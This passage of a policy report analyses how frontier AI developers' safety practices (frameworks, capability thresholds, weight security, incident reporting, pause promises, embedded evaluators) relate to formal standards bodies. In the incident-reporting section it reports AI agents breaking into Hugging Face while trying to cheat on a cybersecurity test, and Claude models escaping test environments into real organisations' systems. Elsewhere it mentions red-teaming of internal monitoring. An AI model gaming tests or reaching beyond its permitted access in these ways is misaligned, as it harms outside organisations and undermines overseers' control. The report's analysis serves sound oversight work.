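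TCP/IP succeeded partly through the market and partly because the American government paid for the research, much of the early software and the networks that gave it its first large group of users.

### Nine cases compared

Years in the table run from the first use or publication of a practice, or from the start of committee work where no practice came first, so the starting points aren't strictly comparable. Classifying the disagreements also required judgement, since most disputes had more than one cause.

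| Case | Kind of standard | Main disagreement | Years to formal standard or public rule | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace safety (ISO 45001) | Externality | Authority | 22 (1996–2018) | Delayed, while a private standard spread |
| Social responsibility (ISO 26000) | Externality | Values | 8 (2002–2010) | Diluted to guidance |
| Do Not Track | Coordination (signal) and externality (duty) | Cost, with values | Never | Browsers sent the signal, most sites ignored it |
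| OSI | Coordination | Cost of changing designs | 7 (1977–1984) | Approved, then displaced by TCP/IP |
| Information security (BS 7799) | Mostly externality | Facts and cost | 12 (1993–2005) | Certifiable standard |
| Food safety (HACCP) | Externality | Authority over inspection | About 30 | Compulsory for many food businesses |
| Bank risk (value-at-risk) | Externality | Cost | About 7 | Binding rule, measure later replaced |
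| Office Open XML | Coordination | Cost and procedure | About 2 (2006–2008) | Approved after appeals |
| PDF | Coordination | Little | 15 (1993–2008) | Approved, widely used |

These nine cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because each was chosen for its clear and well-documented outcome. Practices that a company never offered to anyone else, or that a working group quietly dropped, leave few records and may far outnumber the rest.

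The cases support the prediction that coordination standards spread without enforcement but costly safety practices don't. TCP/IP beat a rival backed by government purchasing rules. Websites mostly ignored Do Not Track, which carried no penalty, while California could punish firms that ignored the signal that succeeded it. OHSAS 18001 reached more than 92,000 certificates with no general law requiring them, but the pressure came from buyers. BSI's 2013 proposal says that companies increasingly demanded safety information from their suppliers to protect their own brands.

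Higher commercial stakes did not consistently lead to longer delays. Office Open XML had some of the highest stakes in the table and took the least time, because the fast track imposed deadlines. PDF took 15 years mainly because Adobe didn't offer it to ISO sooner. In workplace safety, the growing market for certificates helped, because BSI used it as evidence of demand. Simcoe found that commercial interests slow committees down, but that finding comes from drafts within one organisation. Between organisations, differences in procedure seem to matter more.

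The distinction between disputes over a rule's application and disputes over its validity needs a correction, because a challenge to a rule's author can leave the rule itself unharmed. Arguments about who counts as a worker concerned application and, as predicted, left ISO 45001 with a more detailed text. Objections to ISO's authority should have weakened the practice, but its use kept growing. The unions disputed ISO's right to write the rule, not the idea that firms should manage safety. Objections to the content of ISO 26000 did more damage, mostly because they led ISO to give up certification at the start.

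Where forums compete, market power was less decisive than predicted. BSI's move to a private consortium fits the theory, since it had the partners and customers to make another forum work. OSI doesn't fit, because it had the support of many governments and telephone companies but lost to a network that universities and researchers were already using. Inside ISO, a well-organised minority could have a large influence. Unions and their allies blocked one proposal by three votes and probably helped to defeat a later draft that would have passed with two fewer opponents.

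There is little evidence on how much fair procedure affects opposition to a standard. Unions that thought the ILO had been shut out kept criticising ISO 45001 after its publication, and advertisers left the Do Not Track group after losing arguments there. Both groups also disliked how the rules would affect them, so it is hard to tell how much of their opposition came from the way the decisions were made.

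## What frontier developers do, and where they disagree

Frontier developers have seven practices that might become public rules, as HACCP and value-at-risk did. They publish safety frameworks, test models for dangerous capabilities, set capability thresholds, protect model weights, report incidents, admit outside evaluators and promise to pause. Some of these are now common, but companies often mean different things by the same terms.

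### What the frameworks have in common

In its latest count, published on 9 December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Cohere, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. When METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a detailed one. At the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 or soon after, twenty companies had promised to manage severe risks through such frameworks, so eight of them still had not published one by the December count.

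*Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, an early 2025 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, divides a safety framework into three parts: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance. The paper describes frameworks as "novel and rapidly developing" and presents its survey as a starting point for discussion. METR goes further by tallying which developers make which commitments.

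| Promise | Frameworks that include it, of 12 | Companies without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards on what users can obtain | 12 | None |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Set times for testing | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Halting deployment if safeguards are not ready | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
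| Halting development if safeguards are not ready | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing thorough enough to bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Six companies make every promise in the table: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

Publishing a framework takes little effort and leaves the company in control of the text, which probably explains why the practice spread so fast. Developers still disagree about which harms a framework should cover, mostly because their values differ. Most of the twelve frameworks concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, instead covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's list of tracked risks leaves out.

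### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Developers usually test a model during training, before release and after release. For biological risk, they may ask the model expert questions and compare its answers with specialists' answers. They may also run an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. According to METR, Anthropic did both with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and also measured how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate.

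A model may do poorly on such a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out, so a company could report an honest score and still underestimate its model. Seven companies therefore promise full elicitation, which means giving the model the tools, instructions and attempts that a determined user would give it. xAI and Magic make no such promise, and they rely more heavily than most on numerical benchmark scores.

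Researchers also disagree about how much even a thorough test shows. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make results informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that accuracy falls as testers move from a single model to groups of models that act on their own, because each step adds sources of variation.

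This dispute is about measurement, since nobody with a framework argues against testing. A standard that fixed today's tests in detail could entrench a flawed test, as the Basel rule did with value-at-risk.

### One threshold, three definitions

Nine companies set capability thresholds, and all of the largest ones have a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The definitions of these thresholds differ considerably in the wording METR collected in December 2025.

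| | OpenAI: "High" | Anthropic: "CBRN-3" | Google DeepMind: "CBRN uplift level 1" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the model helps | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Which weapons | Known biological and chemical threats | All CBRN weapons | All CBRN weapons |
| Which task | Creating the threat | Making or obtaining the weapon, and deploying it | Developing, preparing or carrying out an attack |
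| How much help | "Meaningful" help that enables the task | "Significantly" helping | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Compared with what | The tools available in 2021 | The definition names no baseline | A world without generative AI |
| Duty before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse | A written safety case that an internal body accepts |

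Suppose a trial finds that 30 percent of science graduates can make a known biological agent with a model's help, compared with 10 percent of those using only 2021 tools. OpenAI would have strong evidence that the model had reached OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic would still have to judge whether the same people could obtain what they needed and deploy a weapon. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the expected harm from the extra 20 percentage points, which depends on how many groups would try and how many people each attack would hurt. The model would add an average of two successes a year if ten groups tried annually (10 × 0.2), but only one every 50 years if one group tried each decade. No laboratory trial can measure the number of attempts, so two companies could accept the same result and reach opposite conclusions.

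The result also depends on what a company compares its model with. If the baseline were whatever was already on the market, each new model would appear to add little danger, even as the total grew. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by using a baseline from before generative AI or a world without it. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so its model could stay below the threshold if a rival's were equally capable.

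The duties differ less than the definitions. In each case the company must strengthen its safeguards before release, and it decides for itself whether they are strong enough. OpenAI adds a higher threshold, "Critical", which requires safeguards even during the model's development.

The companies' cyber thresholds had less in common.

| | OpenAI: "High" | Anthropic (version 2.2) | Google DeepMind: "Cyber uplift level 1" |
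| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws automatically | No formal threshold, though the company monitored the risk | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| What decides the matter | The steps that the model automates | The company's judgement | An estimate of harm |
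| Duty before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None that follows automatically | An accepted safety case |

A model that could break into a well-defended network on its own would have reached OpenAI's threshold. It might have reached Google DeepMind's, depending on the estimate of harm, but it would not have automatically required Anthropic to act. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its policy and now distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones, so this comparison was partly out of date within three months.

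Disagreement over thresholds is partly about facts and partly about values, because evidence can show what a model does but not how much added risk is acceptable. A law or standard that only requires each company to have a threshold does not resolve either part of the disagreement.

### Protecting model weights

Eleven of the twelve companies promise to protect model weights, while fewer promise to set thresholds. Companies have their own reasons to protect weights, which are expensive to produce. Information security also has public standards that developers can borrow. Amazon, for example, cites a named encryption method and a US government standard for the hardware that stores its keys.

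The companies differ over whom they are trying to keep out. xAI says it is protected against a motivated thief who isn't working for a government. It also tries to stop rivals from collecting its models' written reasoning in bulk, because they could use it to build a similar model far more cheaply than from scratch. Microsoft expects models at its highest risk level to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network, and says the necessary practices still require research and investment.

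Companies disagree about how strongly to protect model weights because they can't be sure how capable attackers are, and because stronger protection slows down their own researchers. Companies that release their weights publicly reject such protection for those models. METR points out that safeguards on a model work only as long as the developer keeps control of its weights.

### Reporting incidents

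METR's nine common elements do not include reporting incidents to the public or the government, so there is no comparable count for this practice. Some frameworks do address incident reporting within the company. Microsoft promises channels through which employees, customers and outsiders can report serious incidents to it, and Amazon has procedures for passing reports up to those who can fix the problem. Neither promise requires the company to tell anyone else.

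Events in the summer of 2026 tested the practice. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its agents were the likely attackers, according to OpenAI's technical report. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got out of test environments and into the systems of real organisations, in incidents going back to April.

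California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. The case illustrates a difficulty with voluntary reporting, because a company that reports frankly may supply evidence against itself while a less candid rival avoids trouble. Developers also lack an agreed definition of an incident. If a model escapes from a test but does no damage, one company might count it as an incident and another might not.

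### Promising to pause

A promise to halt development or deployment is the most demanding part of a safety framework. In METR's December count, nine companies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. One of the eight was Anthropic, whose framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included such a promise since 2023.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy replaced that promise with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out Anthropic's plans for better safeguards, and Risk Reports, which regularly assess the dangers of its models. It also separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for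 the whole industry.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone.

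Critics replied that the promise was meant to withstand competitive pressure. Leading developers are rarely far apart, so a promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead may never apply. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that forced a decision.

Anthropic's reasoning matches the payoff table for costly safety practices. But the same incentives existed when Anthropic made the promise, so the company either expected others to follow or thought the cost would be lower. The change also shows that frameworks are not very durable, since Anthropic needed nobody's consent to remove its best-known commitment. METR's count of eight probably overstates how many companies still make that commitment without such a condition.

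Not everything in the policy became weaker. METR, an outside reviewer, examined part of the first Risk Report. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new weaknesses. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to adopt a "slower pace" of development together. Most developers could accept that some future model might be too dangerous to build. They disagree about who should bear the burden of stopping, and about whether it is right to stop when others carry on.

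### Letting outsiders in

Outside testing began well before 2026. OpenAI has given independent groups early versions of its models to test since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Each developer then approved which of its non-public information METR could publish.

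In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at his company, with "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can observe a model during training and question the staff. Later that month six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA) signed a voluntary White House accord, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That is a weaker commitment, because an auditor can work from whatever documents the company sends.

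Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Evaluators wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles included time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

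By late November the two companies had agreed to quite different terms.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff with company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto over findings. Anthropic can redact, and METR can object publicly |
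| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records, and pre-approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |

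Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is the closest to the original promise. Within three weeks it produced a report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say this and to list what was missing, so readers can tell how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the conclusions themselves.

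On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look by trial and error for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, but Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

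Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

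Employees' freedom to talk to evaluators had already caused a dispute. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

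*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. That criticism seems right, given Transluce's own description. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though its publisher is suing OpenAI. The article also points to a practical limit on any such work. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

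Payment raises a separate question about independence. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these assessments, but Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties. ISO/IEC 27001 auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but accreditation bodies supervise them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way to fund them.

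The AI Evaluator Forum has made a first attempt at a public standard with AEF-1, which covers minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to describe its working conditions at OpenAI. AEF-1 comes from evaluators, and no recognised standards body has approved it, but it is specific enough that a developer could accept or refuse it.

Both companies accept the idea of outside evaluation, so the main dispute is about who has authority over it. The companies still choose the evaluators, set the scope and decide what counts as a secret.

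### Developers who do without these practices

None of METR's twelve companies is Chinese. The Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, along with Mistral of France, made the Seoul promise but had no framework in the December count. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used open-weight models, did not sign in Seoul. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or alter it.

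Chinese developers do accept some safety practices. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments from a domestic industry alliance that covered safety testing and transparency. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. Chinese developers may see less need for a voluntary document of the Western kind because they also have to satisfy their government before they offer a chatbot to the public. That explanation is an inference from their situation, and they may also be unwilling to bear the cost while trying to catch up.

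Supporters of open weights have argued their case more publicly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that open models could be safer because many people can examine them, and that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Arthur Mensch of Mistral argued during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act that the law should regulate products built on models, not the models themselves. Both arguments are objections to developers controlling access to dangerous capabilities at all, and not only to how they do it.

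Open release also makes it easier for outsiders to test a model without the developer's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic as partnerships, while METR tested DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen with "no company involvement". METR needed no permission for those tests and faced no redactions, but it could not see how the companies had trained the models or interview the people who trained them. A developer also can't withdraw an open model if a test later reveals a danger.

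### From most settled to most disputed

The ranking below is based more on agreement about what a practice requires than on how many companies claim to follow it. The order involves judgement, particularly in the middle, where testing and the security of model weights could swap places.

| Rank | Practice | Latest count | Kind of disagreement | What remains in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
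| 1 | Publishing a safety framework | 12 companies (December 2025) | Values | Which harms to cover |
| 2 | Protecting model weights | 11 of 12 (December 2025) | Facts and cost | Which attackers to resist, and whether to release weights openly |
| 3 | Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 set times, 7 of 12 promise full elicitation (December 2025) | Facts | What a test result shows about real use |
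| 4 | Setting capability thresholds | 9 of 12 (December 2025) | Facts and values | Where to set them, and against what baseline |
| 5 | Reporting incidents | No comparable count | Cost and facts | What counts as an incident, and whom to tell |
| 6 | Admitting outside evaluators | 6 companies promised an auditor or evaluator (September 2026), 2 have agreed to embed them (November 2026) | Authority | Who sets the scope and controls publication |
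| 7 | Promising to pause | 9 of 12 for deployment, 8 of 12 for development (December 2025, before Anthropic's change) | Cost and values | Whether a company should stop if its rivals do not |

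## What formal standards bodies have done on AI

Formal standards bodies have published a good deal about AI, but very little about the seven practices in frontier developers' safety frameworks. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. Most apply to any kind of AI and cover subjects such as terminology, data quality and bias in classification. The two that matter most to a frontier developer are ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management.

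### What an auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation has for controlling the AI it builds or uses. It follows the same steps as ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but has its own list of 38 controls and requires an organisation to assess how its AI affects people outside the organisation.

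An auditor from a certification company reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the certification companies since 2025.

Suppose a developer's policy requires it to test, before every release, whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can ask for the test records, the name of the person who approved the release, and evidence that somebody acted on a bad result. But the auditor doesn't repeat the test, judge whether it was hard enough, or decide how much risk is acceptable. The standard sets no capability thresholds, so two developers with very different thresholds could both be certified.

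ISO/IEC 23894 contains guidance but no requirements, so an organisation cannot fail an audit against it. It applies ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. The medical device standard, ISO 14971, instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

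The choice of definition could matter a great deal to a frontier developer. If a release has a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic, the epidemic counts in full under the medical definition, but under ISO 31000 it counts only to the extent that avoiding it is one of the company's objectives. The guidance does tell organisations to consider effects on individuals and communities, so a careful company might reach the same answer under either definition, though a careless one could more easily reach a different answer.

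### Current work on frontier models

Several newer projects come closer to what frontier developers do.

| Project | Subject | Latest known stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI | Draft, on SC 42's agenda in April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Guidance on the risks of generative AI | In development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | What information an AI incident report should contain | In development, July 2026 |
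| ISO/IEC 26200 | Evaluating large language models | Proposal, vote closed in December 2025 |
| No number yet | Safety of AI models, systems and applications | Preliminary item at SC 42, May 2026 |
| INCITS 594202x | Managing the unique risks of frontier AI | American project, open to participants in June 2026 |

Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes 42119-8 as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. It would give developers a common method for such tests, including red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A common method is useful, but it does not determine which test result should stop a release.

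The guidance on generative AI has been in progress since at least October 2024, when a ballot on starting the project opened, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568*. The guidance covers the sources of risk, the people they affect and possible controls. One reason for such work, according to a proposal form on the Bureau of Indian Standards website, is that no standard defined who was responsible for which risk when several companies build and run a generative system.

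The proposal on language models would not cover most frontier developers. It applies to open, general-purpose models and excludes proprietary ones, according to *ISO/IEC NP 26200*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models are proprietary.

The preliminary item is more promising. Its leader is James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks, according to Z/Yen's podcast notice *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). Gealy also edits 42119-8 and co-edits Europe's draft standard on AI risk management. But countries have not yet voted on whether to start writing a standard.

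The American project most closely matches a safety framework. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a framework for managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. The work belongs to INCITS, an ANSI-accredited standards developer. INCITS also prepares American positions for SC 42, so its finished text could fairly easily become an international proposal.

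Frontier developers support this project through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they fund. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, publicly endorsed the project. The forum had already commented on an outline for an American testing standard in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists the forum's reports on thresholds and capability assessments, which could supply a first draft of some clauses.

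In Europe, a joint CEN and CENELEC committee called JTC 21 writes the standards for the AI Act. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and had 35 more in preparation. Its current work mostly concerns what the Act calls high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing. The main projects cover risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity, data and bias, and none has general-purpose models in its title. The European Commission has put off standards for those models to test its code of practice first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

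### Europe's late standards

CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk uses of AI. Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, had reported that April that they expected to finish in 2026.

That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls "exceptional". A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed the delays mainly on a shortage of technical expertise and promised to check before public consultation whether each draft could qualify as a harmonised standard.

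CEN and CENELEC adopted one of the main standards, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. Adoption alone doesn't give firms a presumption of conformity, because the European Commission must review the standard first, according to its *General FAQ*.

The EU postponed parts of the law because the standards weren't ready. An amending act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It moved the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. CEN and CENELEC cannot suspend a law, but their delay in finishing the standards had much the same effect.

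Faster drafting may also make the process harder for outsiders to follow. JTC 21 doesn't publish its agendas, minutes or membership. When someone complained, the Commission replied that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the minutes widely, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the Court of Justice's ruling on public access covered only finished standards. The ruling left open whether the public has a right to see how a committee wrote them.

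### When companies define compliance themselves

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that when standards are late, companies get to decide what the law means, because they have to prepare for it anyway. A statute sets a general duty, such as effective human oversight, and leaves the detail to a standard that doesn't arrive. The company writes down what it thinks the duty requires and how its system complies. When the system harms someone, a court or regulator has little else to judge the system against, so the company's document becomes the measure of compliance.

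Just Security gives the example of an agency that uses AI to look for benefit fraud. If the system wrongly flags 2 percent of 100,000 honest claimants, 2,000 people are falsely accused. Without a standard for acceptable errors, the only written figure may come from the agency or its supplier.

The article's evidence comes mainly from three cases. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. There was no published error limit, which might have forced an earlier correction. American employers who use AI to choose staff still rely on 1978 federal guidelines written for paper tests. A Canadian AI bill failed in 2025 after critics complained that it left its most important definitions to later regulations.

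The argument is a prediction about what courts will do, because none of these examples is a case in which a court judged a company by the company's own document, and Just Security cites no such ruling. The Dutch scandal shows the harm that can follow when there is no benchmark. The American guidelines came from public agencies, so they show that a government can provide one. The Canadian bill never took effect. No court could yet have ruled on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties, since they don't apply until December 2027.

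There are also reasons to doubt that developers' own safety practices can become stable public standards. *Standard Setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, notes that a company may follow a guide from an industry alliance, but that doing so gives it no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. American courts have long been willing to find a whole industry's practice inadequate. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. The appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

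Still, the judges in *T.J. Hooper* could easily understand what a radio did and what it cost. A judge deciding whether a test of a frontier model was adequate will depend much more on experts, many of whom work for developers. So company documents will probably influence AI cases more than industry custom influenced that one, but they probably won't decide them.

Just Security also proposes a useful test for any AI rule, which is whether a regulator can use it to measure a company against something other than the company's own choices. ISO/IEC 42001 meets this test only in part, because it requires a company to have a process, but the auditor then checks the company largely against policies the company wrote itself.

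### What fifty experts said about standards

Roberts and Ziosi studied whether formal bodies could do better. They interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, work for rival organisations such as industry consortia, or use standards in government and business. They chose a wide mix because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them. Their case study was fairness in large language models, a relatively mature subject in AI policy.

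Interviewees thought well of the formal bodies' reputation and procedures, but said few companies adopted their AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001 was an exception, and its users included Anthropic. One reason for the low adoption was that consortia and government institutes publish documents that serve much the same purpose, and people felt overwhelmed by the choice. Certification also gave companies little incentive to adopt the standards. A language model may change soon after an auditor approves it, and AI has few dominant customers who could insist on certification, as large retailers do with their suppliers.

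Some interviewees doubted that one international standard on questions of values could suit every legal system. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80 percent of the most successful group's. For example, an employer that hires 50 percent of male applicants should hire at least 40 percent of female applicants. One interviewee said that applying a standard built on this rule would be illegal in Britain. SC 42 has avoided such conflicts by staying general. One of its reports treats bias as a kind of inaccuracy and doesn't deal with fairness directly.

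SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but not everyone who may attend can take part effectively. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid company representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Some large technology companies also place experts on several national committees, each of which gives the company another chance to influence the result.

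OpenAI, by contrast, was reportedly "largely absent", as were several other developers of advanced AI. Interviewees said these companies had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it, since their products work well without common standards. This evidence is second-hand, and the committees publish too little about attendance for anyone to check it. However, OpenAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose support for the American project suggests that the company was becoming less absent by 2026.

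The last problem was that the work was slow. Researchers have well-tested ways to reduce bias in systems that sort people into categories, but fewer for models that write text on any subject, so formal bodies have less agreement to build on. Efforts to include more people also slowed the work, because newcomers reopened questions the committee had nearly settled.

Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses. Newer organisations could replace the formal bodies, as happened with internet standards, but those were coordination standards. Formal bodies could make more use of their fast procedures, though these are still slow compared with AI development and allow less scrutiny. Roberts and Ziosi preferred a division of labour, in which formal bodies would write general standards on well-established ("trailing-edge") matters and leave detailed tests to faster partners such as industry consortia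 and government AI institutes.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a formal link to the ISO and IEC committees, but Roberts and Ziosi found the committees' links with government AI institutes weak. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety could write standards such as safety thresholds together. It rates that group high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, because it would exclude most of the world.

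### How far the findings apply to catastrophic risk

Roberts and Ziosi say their case study isn't meant to represent every AI issue. But their finding on adoption probably applies to dangerous-capability tests, because a standard for those tests would also be an externality standard. Their finding on speed may apply even more strongly, because methods for testing biological or cyber risk are newer than those for measuring bias.

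Countries define discrimination differently, but no government openly defends helping terrorists make a biological weapon, so disagreement over values should be narrower about that risk. Countries would still have to settle how much risk to accept for the sake of a useful model, and who may decide. Those questions are hard, but regulators of aircraft and nuclear power have had to answer similar ones.

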